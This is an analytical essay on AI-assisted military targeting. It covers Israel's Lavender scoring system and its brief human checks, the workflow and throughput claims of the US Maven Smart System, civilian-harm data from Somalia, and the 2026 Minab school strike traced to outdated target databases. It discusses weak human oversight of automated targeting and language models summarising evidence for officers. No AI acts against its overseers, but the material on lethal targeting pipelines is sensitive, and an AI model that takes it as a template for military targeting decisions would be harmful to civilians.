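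The length of the list is another reason to doubt that it was 90% accurate. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine. If a list of 37,000 names was 90% accurate, it contained 33,300 real members. Some of the additional members could have been from Islamic Jihad, but Lavender would still have had to find nearly every member of both groups, including junior men whom Israel had not routinely tracked before the war, according to B. The estimate may have been too low, but it is more likely that the longest version of the list was less accurate than the sample, or that it counted people as members whom the estimate left out.

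B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. Even when the label was correct and the original owner belonged to Hamas, the phone could lead the air force to another man's home.

The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reported that Israel routinely ran its systems at confidence levels as low as 80%. This is consistent with the 90% accuracy figure. If the scores were accurate probabilities and the army accepted every name scoring 80% or higher, the list might well be about 90% right on average, while a fifth of the names near the cutoff would be wrong.

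### More targets from the same evidence

B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that 37,000 was a peak and that the total kept changing, depending on where the army set the threshold.

A hypothetical example shows why a list's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether to lower the threshold. Suppose 10,000 people score above 90 and 5% of them are civilians. Another 12,000 score between 80 and 90, and 25% of those are civilians. If a commander lowers the threshold from 90 to 80, the list grows to 22,000 names without any new evidence, and the share of civilians on it rises from 5% to 16%. The 16% understates the risk of the commander's decision, because the decision added only the 12,000 people, 25% of whom are civilians. The 90% accuracy that Israeli staff found isn't enough to judge whether such a change is acceptable, because they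 sampled the list as it stood that week.

The army could also lengthen the list by defining a Hamas operative more broadly. B. recalled periods when it did this, and the machine "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel" and police officers. He thought it a shame to waste bombs on them, because they helped the Hamas government but posed no real danger to soldiers.

Widening the target category is harder to notice than lowering the threshold. If the army lowers the threshold, an inspector who takes a fresh sample will find more mistakes. But if the army widens the category to include policemen, marking a policeman no longer counts as a mistake, so the list gets longer and its measured accuracy may even go up.

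The same thing can happen with buildings, even without software. The IDF called some high-rises and public buildings "power targets". Officers who helped choose them in earlier wars told +972 that they looked for towers where they could attribute half a floor to Hamas. One former official said every building in Gaza has something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wants to turn a tower into a target can find a way. Of the 2,687 targets the army said it bombed in the first five days of the war, 1,329 were power targets. The air force's chief of staff said all of these attacks had a legitimate military target.

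Superiors demanded targets. "They really shouted at us," B. said. A member of the division that prepares targets told +972 that its staff felt judged by how many they produced. General Clark's demand for two thousand targets had put similar pressure on planners in 1999. Another officer, who was not senior, decided on his own to add about 1,200 people to the tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen. He said this made sense to him at the time, but in retrospect it seemed a serious decision.

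A long list can make it easy to drop a target when someone else supplies the reason. An officer whom Abraham calls C. said that if somebody called off an attack, he simply moved on, because another 36,000 names were waiting. But he had little incentive to spend an hour looking for a reason himself, since he would get through fewer targets and nobody was counting the civilians he took off the list.

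### Twenty seconds a name

Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 working hours at 20 seconds each and 18,500 hours at 30 minutes each. Ten reviewers working eight-hour days would finish the quick check in under three days and the longer one in about 231 days.

The army could have replaced the quick check with a slower review if it had been willing to divert staff or accept a shorter list. Its targets division had hundreds of officers and soldiers, according to +972. Three hundred reviewers could have spent half an hour on every name in about eight working days. They had other work, though, and half an hour might not reveal that a man had given away his phone.

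B.'s workload also suggests that he had time for longer checks. He said he checked dozens of names a day. Sixty names at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, and if he had done nothing else in an eight-hour day, he could have spent eight minutes on each. Another officer defended the short check by saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and time, and that the army had to live with the machine's margin of error. By his account, the army kept the check short because it put little value on identifying junior suspects correctly.

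The National described the 20-second review as a procedure for a "time constrained target". The constraint makes sense for the man's location, since he may leave the house within the hour. An analyst could have examined his supposed membership well in advance, because his name could be on Lavender's list for days before the tracking program sent an alert.

Checking the voice had some value. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, and that a woman now uses the phone in 20 of those cases. An officer who listens to every recording would remove those 20 names and hardly ever reject a real militant, which would lower the share of wrong names from 10% to about 8%. He would override 2% of the names but couldn't detect any of the other 80 errors, however attentive he was. "I had zero added value as a human," B. said, "apart from being a stamp of approval." If his account is accurate, the oversight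 was nominal.

B. nevertheless trusted the machine more than his colleagues. Everyone there had lost people on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel, and he preferred a statistical procedure to the judgement of a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." His argument has some force, because a grieving analyst with half an hour might have approved just as many names. But people in the same army set the threshold and decided whom to count as an operative during those same weeks, so their anger could still affect the list.

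### How far the two accounts fit

Elliott thinks both sides may be telling the truth. On his reading, the IDF describes what the tools are for and how targeting should work, and the officers describe what happened under pressure. He notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure.

This reading resolves much of the disagreement. Lavender could be a database that also produces scores, and its output could become a list of people to attack only after an officer approved it, however briefly. Shoshani's two approvals could both have taken place. Schrader pointed out that the army's distinction is unclear because Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of suspected members is also a list of potential targets.

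The IDF denies using a system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, but Abraham's officers, the Washington Post's sources and the lecturer from Unit 8200 all describe one. The army may mean that no machine makes the final identification, though this is hard to reconcile with the word "predict". The IDF also says its directives require an independent examination of every target, while the officers say the army told them they needn't do this for junior suspects. A written order from October 2023 would show which account of the rules is right.

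The legal review may have been more substantial than the check on the name. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan argue that the software is only a preliminary step before lawyers and senior intelligence officers examine a target. Mimran says these reviewers reject some of the machine's proposals "at times", which leaves the rejection rate unclear. Elliott doubts that the reviewers could have been diligent, because the air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he guesses that about ten lawyers were on duty at any moment.

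By these figures, though, each lawyer would have had nearly 17 minutes per target, 50 times as long as B. spent on a name. The spokesman's lower count of 2,687 targets over roughly the same days would allow more time. A lawyer can do useful work in 17 minutes, such as questioning the estimate of civilian deaths. But if a plumber is listed in the file as a militant, the lawyer would have to reopen the intelligence to discover the error.

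In comments on Elliott's article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that Elliott had accepted anonymous testimony without enough scrutiny. Cox also argued that lawyers need not review every target file, and that an army that can't do so in a large war is not necessarily careless. They also disagreed about Fire Factory, an Israeli program that both develops targets and chooses weapons. Elliott thinks intelligence staff should stay separate from the people who carry out strikes, so that the people carrying out strikes don't end up deciding whom to kill. Cox answered that the two groups work closely together for good reason, and that separating them would put more civilians at risk. Cox's objection to the anonymous testimony is strong, but it doesn't explain why the army's own officer had described the threshold in a lecture.

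The officers Abraham interviewed also disagree about timing. Several said that the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. One officer, E., said that mass strikes on junior militants lasted only for the first week or two. Another said that officers added everyone on the list to the tracking programs a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. The officers may have served in different units or misremembered the dates. Either way, the roughly 15,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry counted in the first six weeks should not all be attributed to Lavender, since half of the targets in the first five days were towers and public buildings.

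### What policy decided

The army, not its software, decided that junior militants could be killed at home. The officers said that after 7 October it began treating every member of Hamas's armed wing this way, where earlier it had done so only with senior commanders. Two of them said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. recalled that the limit began at 15, fell to five after a week, and then rose again. An American general who had helped run the war against Islamic State said that the limit in that war was typically zero for a low-level commander, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

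An officer called A. gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If the army bombs 100 such houses and every label is right, it kills 100 militants and 1,000 civilians. If 10% of the labels are wrong, it kills 90 militants and 1,010 civilians. A reviewer who removed all ten wrong names would save 110 civilians, about a tenth of the total. A rule against bombing family homes would save at least 1,000, about nine times as many.

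+972 Magazine returned to the subject in *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, and a defender of the army's procedures might agree with its title. *Israel’s Targeting AI*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that lawyers must sign off on every target and that Israeli personnel knowingly approve every strike. Critics and defenders can therefore agree that people were responsible, though they disagree about whether they acted lawfully.

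B. said the army had not known who the junior operatives were. Without Lavender or many more analysts, it would therefore have carried out far fewer strikes on their homes, even with permission to bomb them. The software also made the limit on civilian deaths easier to meet. According to the officers, it estimated how many people were in a house by reducing the number who had lived there before the war by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half the neighbourhood had left, a house where ten people had lived was counted as holding five.

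But families tend to leave together. Suppose two houses had ten civilians each and one family has fled. The software estimates five civilians in each house, which is the correct average, but one house has ten and the other has none. "Where's Daddy?" sends an alert when a suspect comes home, and he is more likely to return to a house where his family has stayed. So the army bombs the house with ten civilians in it, even though its limit is five. One officer said that the model was "not connected to reality" and recalled that the army bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

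In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to find out who had died. The officers said the army stopped doing this for junior suspects to save time, and the air force told them only whether the building had come down. An officer who had approved a strike on a civilian by mistake would not have heard about it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

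## How the Maven Smart System arranges targeting work

The Maven Smart System is an American decision-support system that combines intelligence from many sources, marks possible targets on a map and moves each one through the stages that lead to a strike. The Israeli officers described separate programs for scoring people, recommending buildings and tracking phones, whereas Maven puts most of the work on one platform. The people who design its screens therefore strongly influence which questions each person in the targeting process gets to answer.

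### From drone video to every command

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because it had more drone video than its analysts could watch. According to *Kill Chain*, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said that thousands of analysts were spending 80% of their time on mundane tasks. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), Kraus's review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes an early demonstration that cost $120,000 and put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. Much of what outsiders know about the project comes from the hundreds of interviews conducted by Manson, a Bloomberg reporter.

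The team first deployed its software in the field in December 2017, in Somalia, where American special operators found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help they later found that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles, though more than half of its detections were still wrong. During one raid it detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

After employees protested, Google, then the project's best-known contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract. Palantir, a data-analysis company, built the platform that became the Maven Smart System. In 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to pass possible targets to Ukrainian forces. It passed 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

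*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that by early 2026 Maven was licensed to every US combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as space. That March the deputy secretary of defense signed a memo making it a program of record, which gives it a protected place in the budget. By then it had more than 20,000 users, according to *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (Tom's Hardware). American forces were relying on it in Iran, where they had bombed a school in Minab on the first day of the war.

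### One truck on the screen

Many details of the current Maven Smart System are secret. Kevin Baker's *Kill Chain* pieces the workflow together from Palantir's demonstrations, conference talks and training material. Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) describes it from interviews and an exercise her research team attended. The two accounts agree well enough that we can use them to follow an imaginary grey truck, parked beside a warehouse, through the system.

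Maven combines feeds from different sensors into one object on a map. For example, it may merge a satellite photograph of a truck, a radar return from something metallic, and a phone signal from roughly the same place. The operator can choose which detection algorithms to run, but engineers have already chosen which feeds to connect, and software has already matched the three traces. If the phone belongs to a man walking past, the map may not show the error. Before Maven, an analyst would have compared the traces by hand across eight or nine separate systems, which was slow and allowed copying mistakes but required the analyst to look at each trace.

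Next, a computer-vision model draws a yellow box around the truck to mark it as a potential target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that the military must not strike. The operator chooses which boxes to examine, but other people chose the categories, the training images and the threshold for drawing a box. As in Belgrade, a harmless building may have no blue outline because nobody recorded it.

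The operator can then record the truck as a formal detection and send it into the targeting process with three clicks. The operator can also decline to do so, but the same three clicks are enough whether the evidence is good or bad.

The truck now appears in the first of several columns on a screen that resembles a project-management board. Each column is a stage of the process with its own question for staff to decide, and the truck moves from left to right as they complete the stages. Somebody has already chosen the columns and their order. This can be a local decision, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that users of such systems can design their own workflows, with steps in parallel or in sequence. An officer working in a late column could still ask whose truck it is, though that isn't the task there.

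When the truck reaches the weapon-assignment stage, the software shows a ranked list of aircraft or guns and the munitions they could use, and the officer picks one. The designers chose how to rank the options, and prioritising the quickest shot could put a different weapon at the top than prioritising the smallest blast.

Finally, the package goes to an officer for approval or straight to execution, depending on who is using the system. The approving officer can stop the strike. But by then several colleagues have each moved the truck to the next stage, which can look like several confirmations, as the signatures did in Belgrade. Maven can also tailor what users see to their role and security clearance. This protects secrets, but the reviewer may have less information than the analyst who made the three clicks.

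An accurate detection can still lead to an attack on the wrong people. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the American raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a farm worker who lost his right arm, said he and two friends had been driving home from an olive press. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and has not released the results of a second review.

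If Barakat is right, the software correctly identified a vehicle. People in the middle of a raid, with little time, inferred that it was dangerous. But they would not have had to judge it if Maven hadn't drawn their attention to it.

### What the speed figures count

The best-known claim about Maven is that 20 people can use it to do work that took 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco reports that, in exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the 2003 targeting cell with about 20 people. In an exercise, it is easier to measure how fast targets move through the process than whether they were what the staff believed.

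Sources also give hourly and daily rates that look contradictory. Probasco, the earliest source here for the figure of 1,000 an hour, writes that Army leaders hoped units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. According to Tom's Hardware, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency then ran Maven, said in March 2026 that the system could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson gives daily figures of around 1,000 targets before the system included language models and 5,000 with them.

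In an interview that Hendrix published as *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson said American forces had hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and more than 12,000 by early April, or roughly 300 a day. She added that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

Baker divided the hourly goal of 1,000 decisions among the team's 20 people, which gives each person 50 decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds. The table applies the same calculation to the other rates, assuming 20 people are on duty around the clock. The real headquarters surely have more staff, so the last column only serves to compare the rates.

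| Rate | What it counts | Staff time for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour | Decisions, including dismissals (a goal) | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 an hour | Recommendations the software can generate | 72 seconds, if staff read them all |
| 5,000 a day | Targets processed, with language models | 5.8 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | Targets processed, without language models | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 in a day | Targets hit on the first day in Iran | 29 minutes |
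| About 300 a day | Average hit in Iran until early April | 96 minutes |

Most of the contradiction disappears when we distinguish recommendations, decisions and strikes. A thousand recommendations an hour would be 24,000 a day, far more than anyone reports using, so Whitworth was probably describing a peak. Baker sometimes treats the goal as the normal pace of work. He writes that nobody was going to search for the Minab school "at a thousand decisions an hour", but 1,000 strikes on the first day average about 42 an hour. Planners can also prepare targets years before a war, so rapid bombing doesn't show how long anyone spent on the target files.

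The 72 seconds are an average, and some decisions need much less. If 900 of the 1,000 are obvious dismissals that take ten seconds each, the team has ten and a half minutes for each of the other 100. But the 72 seconds have to cover everyone who handles a target. If an analyst, a weapons officer, a lawyer and a commander must all look at each one, they get an average of 18 seconds apiece.

According to Probasco, General Michael Kurilla, who led the corps when the exercises began, judged the project's leaders by how efficient targeting became. This kind of measure has misled the US Air Force before. In the late 1960s, it scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail and used computers to direct aircraft to the convoys they seemed to detect. *Kill Chain* recounts that the CIA found the Air Force had claimed to destroy or damage more trucks in a single year than were thought to exist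 in all of North Vietnam. Maven's operators can look at pictures, which the Air Force's computers could not provide, so a recording of an engine is much less likely to fool them. But the number of targets processed is still a poor guide to how many were correct.

### Deciding and executing

Baker's main argument is about the division of labour more than speed. He takes it from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which argued that managers gain control of work by separating conception from execution. A worker who plans and carries out a job can use judgement that the manager can't control. Baker thinks Maven moves the planning into the system, so that targeting staff carry out decisions made elsewhere.

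Baker finds support in a book by Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, who writes that "software is now at the helm". Karp admires the way bees in a swarm pass on information without weekly reports or meetings to prepare for other meetings. Baker thinks staff used those meetings to exercise the informal judgement that procedures depend on. The rules of engagement still appear as columns on the board, but staff no longer discuss how to apply them.

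His best evidence comes from the air operations centre that ran the 2003 campaign in Iraq. Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe, who studied it, found that American officers pressed ahead on their shifts while British officers stopped to reconsider the risks. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The British also worked under stricter rules of engagement, so pausing may not fully explain their results.

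Meetings didn't reliably catch mistakes in the older, slower process, though. The CIA held three meetings about the Belgrade target and missed the error. In 2003 Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, and none killed the intended person. Baker blames the speed of that cycle, but the intelligence was bad, and discussing it for longer might have changed little.

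Soldiers also have more influence over Maven than Braverman's factory workers had over their machines. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and told the developers, who improved it. The corps and its contractors revised the software every 90 days, and each round ended in an exercise. The soldiers thus took part in conception as well as execution, but they did so in training, with engineers present. A captain at one of the other commands who doubts a yellow box during a war may have nobody to call. Baker's argument is therefore more convincing for people who receive the finished system and work through its queue than for the unit that helped to build it.

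### The targeter who came to click "accept"

Manson interviewed an army artillery targeter who was at first sceptical of Maven but came round to it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little sense of why the machine had flagged them, according to GZERO Media. Manson thinks the pace of the work is quietly eroding the ability to cross-check.

He would also have accepted nearly everything if nearly all the detections were correct, and no public source gives their error rate, so this doesn't prove automation bias. The early models' poor accuracy explains why he began as a sceptic. *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's article, reports Manson's finding that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10%.

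The models have presumably improved a great deal since then, and a targeter who used them every day would have noticed. He would mostly have noticed the improvement in detecting vehicles, because he could see at a glance whether a box contained one. Whether the vehicle belonged to an enemy is harder to tell from above, and he might seldom learn the answer. His trust could therefore grow from correct detections and extend to judgements about whether a vehicle is the enemy's. This is speculation about one man's experience, but the problem would affect anyone who gets feedback only on whether a vehicle is present.

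After he accepted a target, other people still had to approve the strike. They may have rejected many of the targets he passed on, but they may equally have assumed that he had checked them.

### The case for the software

Shanahan's analysts spent hours staring at screens. The military argues that if a machine watches the video, analysts can think about what it means. Probasco adds that without Maven, the process is manual and open to error at every step, from collecting data to matching munitions. The outdated databases that contributed to the Belgrade bombing offer some support for this claim.

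Better records can also expose bad habits. Cukor, the Marine colonel who later ran Project Maven, helped bring an earlier Palantir system to Afghanistan in 2011. Kraus relates that the system revealed that American forces had raided one location at least 20 times. Lindsay's unit in Iraq, which used spreadsheets, could not easily have found such a pattern.

Supporters also claim that the software saves civilians. One member of the Maven team blamed resistance at Google for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in an American drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul, arguing that better algorithms would have prevented the strike. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson that people always say it will save lives but "don't really specify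 how". Kraus replies that software could spot civilians whom people overlook. That is plausible, but a model helps only if its designers train it to look for civilians and an officer has time to act on what it finds.

The military's own numbers allow a rough check of the promise that analysts will have more time for hard judgements. Suppose that 80% of the work of the 2,000 people in 2003 was mundane, and that software now does all of it. The remaining 20% would still occupy 400 people, but the corps used 20. The check is only rough because Shanahan's 80% described intelligence analysts in general, and many of the 2,000 did other jobs. But removing mundane work would not explain a hundredfold cut in staff, so some of the judgement must have gone too, unless people outside the cell were supplying it.

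Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the Iran campaign, gave the military's other assurance in March 2026, when he wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He also credited AI with reducing work that took hours or days to seconds. Nothing in the reporting on Maven contradicts his claim that humans make the final decisions. General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it was helping Ukraine, is less sure that they always will. He agreed with Manson that Maven is a weapons system and said that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

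### What language models do inside Maven

After the Minab strike, much of the public argument was about Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic. Baker thinks this was a distraction. Maven finds targets with computer vision and sensor fusion, which are years older than language models. Palantir added Claude and its rivals in late 2024 to summarise documents and to write and answer queries. Baker says they do not detect targets, process radar or match weapons to targets.

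Manson describes a larger role for language models. According to her, the number of targets the system could process in a day rose from 1,000 to 5,000 once it included these models, one of which was Claude. She also told Hendrix that US forces were using Claude in Maven during the Iran war.

These accounts are compatible if reading was the bottleneck. On the scale of the table above, increasing from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day cuts the staff time per target from about 29 minutes to six. A model that only searches and summarises could save those 23 minutes without analysing satellite images, if staff had been spending them on reading reports and writing up packages.

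Baker also says that the language model was "never what mattered", but this doesn't follow. If the ninth page of a report on the warehouse mentions a charity that rents the back half, and the model's summary omits it, the officer will approve a strike on a military store without knowing about the charity. The model will have selected the evidence the officer saw, even though it didn't select the target. No public source shows how often such omissions happen, or how many officers read the original reports.

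The accounts also differ on how deeply Claude was embedded. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 over limits on military use and turned to OpenAI. Baker calls replacing one model with another "often just a simple configuration change". Analysts cited by Tom's Hardware thought removing Claude from classified networks might take up to 18 months. Both may be right, since an engineer can redirect queries to a new model in minutes, but testing and certifying that model for classified networks takes much longer.

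Whitworth said that by June 2026 Maven would start sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", with "no human hands" producing or distributing it. He spoke of a template, which needn't involve a language model, but an officer who receives such a report still has no human author to ask about what was left out.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The closest thing to a measurement of Maven's effect on civilians comes from Somalia. Shabibi's November 2026 study for The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, compares alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those in the two years after.

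Airwars keeps a database of every known American air and ground action in Somalia since 2007. According to The Intercept (2020), the database draws on military statements, news reports, photographs, social media posts and internal documents that journalists obtained under freedom-of-information law. Bot Mutiny gives the study's figures. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
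|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths tripled, but most of the rise came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

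The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap at least that large would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

The counts are also uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria can lead researchers to attribute other countries' attacks to the United States. The study's minimum of 104 deaths in four years exceeds the lower estimate of 91 that Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives for the entire campaign since 2007. The Airwars estimate leaves out weakly sourced reports, so the study probably includes some of them. The American military had confirmed five civilian deaths in all, which is almost certainly too few given the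 number of separate local reports.

### Maven or the looser rules

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened this standard, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Shabibi names these changes and says other factors contributed to the rise in deaths.

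The looser rules for approving strikes could explain the whole increase without any software. They let more officers approve strikes on weaker evidence in Somalia, where evidence was already thin. A senior Somali security official told The Nation for *Death From Above* that there wasn't enough intelligence to justify strikes. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that a later investigation of 884 air operations in four countries also linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes. That investigation used Airwars data too, so it can't independently confirm the Somali counts.

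Maven's early history makes it an even less likely cause. The operators in Somalia disconnected the software at first, so it could not have affected anyone for part of the "after" period, though it is unclear for how long. According to Garowe Online's article on an Airwars report, *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths*, civilian harm from airstrikes in Somalia fell by about 75% after the pandemic began in 2020. The military was expanding Maven in those years, so such a fall would be unexpected if the software had been the main cause of the deaths, unless the military had stopped using it in Somalia.

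Maven may still have contributed to the deaths. One of its purposes was to find more targets, so it may have caused some of the extra strikes, and an analyst who adjusts for the number of strikes would then remove part of the effect he wants to measure. The looser rules may also have made the software more dangerous, because a doubtful detection that would rarely have led to a strike under the old standard could lead to one under the new standard. The software and the looser rules would then both have contributed to any resulting death.

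The study is stronger evidence against the claim that early Maven protected civilians. Shabibi found no sign that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Deaths might have risen even further without it, but those who argue this have not produced evidence.

The dates of the strikes could show whether the rise began after the rules changed but before the software arrived, in which case Maven didn't start it. Learning more would require knowing which strikes used Maven's detections, which the Pentagon rarely discloses and may not know. An American official said that later strikes in Iraq, in February 2024, had used AI targeting, and the military accepted that one of them had killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about it, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

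## The Minab school strike of February 2026

Officials have described Maven's part in one strike in Iran. On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American targeting records still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, although it had operated openly as a school for years.

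The physical evidence points to the United States. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, and Just Security notes that no other country in the war is known to operate them. Bellingcat, a group that investigates public video and images, located footage of a Tomahawk hitting the Guard's naval base next to the school on the same day. It is harder to establish how the school became a target. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so nearly all public information about who made which decisions comes from unnamed officials.

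### How many people died

Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, and CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* repeated that toll. In early April, the general prosecutor in Minab gave a lower final figure of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists these dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a pregnant teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic.

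Amnesty International also puts the toll at 156. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed parents, teachers and rescue workers, gives the same figure, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Kill Chain* gives 175 to 180 and describes most of the victims as girls, but the prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls.

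The prosecutor's figure is probably the best available. He works for the Iranian state, but he accounted for each group of victims and arrived at a lower total than state media did. Amnesty and Drop Site agree with him, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they started from his list.

### From military compound to school

Satellite images and leaks from the American inquiry give this sequence:

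- In 2013 the building stands inside the Guard's compound, according to Straight Arrow News.
- By 2016 a fence separates it from the base, and it has its own entrance.
- By 2017 the new walls and entrances look complete, and Google Earth shows an outdoor play area, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*
- In 2018 an image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.
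- In 2019 an American intelligence analyst notices the changes and records them in a system with no link to the main targeting database.
- In December 2025 an image shows dozens of children in the schoolyard, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026).

The school could be found without a satellite. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) points out that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

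Reports differ on how old the military's information was. CNN's sources said the record for the base beside the school was more than ten years old, and *Kill Chain* dates the last update to 2013 or earlier. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An image from 2019 would already have shown the wall and probably the painted playground. If the seven-year figure is right, someone may have had an image of a school and left the military label in place.

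The leaked accounts also differ on how the military labeled the building. Bloomberg's sources describe a Revolutionary Guard facility, but one person told The Washington Post (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. In all of these accounts, the military attacked the building without establishing its current use.

### Two databases and a note that reached neither commander nor list

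The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which provides the American military with intelligence on foreign forces, oversees the two databases at the centre of the case. The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) holds the official records that officers use to develop targets. It dates from the 1980s, and analysts still enter much of its data by hand. The DIA intends to replace it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), a newer platform that uses AI, but the transition is years behind schedule.

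An analyst who notices a new wall can record it in another intelligence tool, but officers who build a strike list from MIDB will not see the note unless somebody also changes the record there. In 2019, seven years before the strike, an analyst noted the relevant change in another tool, and nobody updated MIDB. Similarly, the correct address of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was in records that the reviewers did not search.

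The Pentagon had reason to expect this sort of failure. The Decoder, summarising Bloomberg's June reporting, adds that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official database. Some of the military's target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, flagged long-standing deficiencies in MIDB.

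Officials kept revalidating the site as a legitimate military target after the analyst raised the concern, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The letter doesn't describe what the revalidation involved. If reviewers only had to confirm that a Revolutionary Guard naval facility was still worth attacking, they would have said yes every time, and each review would have given the record a more recent approval without anyone having looked at the building.

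Air Force Times reported that, after the strike, members of Congress asked, "did a human verify the accuracy of this target?" Several people may well have done so, but it is more useful to ask what each of them compared the target's record with.

### The warnings that records were out of date

On 7 July 2026 CNN reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the MIDB and MARS databases both carried warnings that some intelligence on Iranian targets was years out of date and needed checking before use. A target could go onto a strike list only with a senior officer's approval, and senior commanders approved some of the flagged targets anyway.

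Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it directly contributed to the strike on the school. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) quotes one source as saying, "It was obviously old info." Common Dreams and many other outlets carried the story, but they repeated what CNN's three sources said without confirming it independently.

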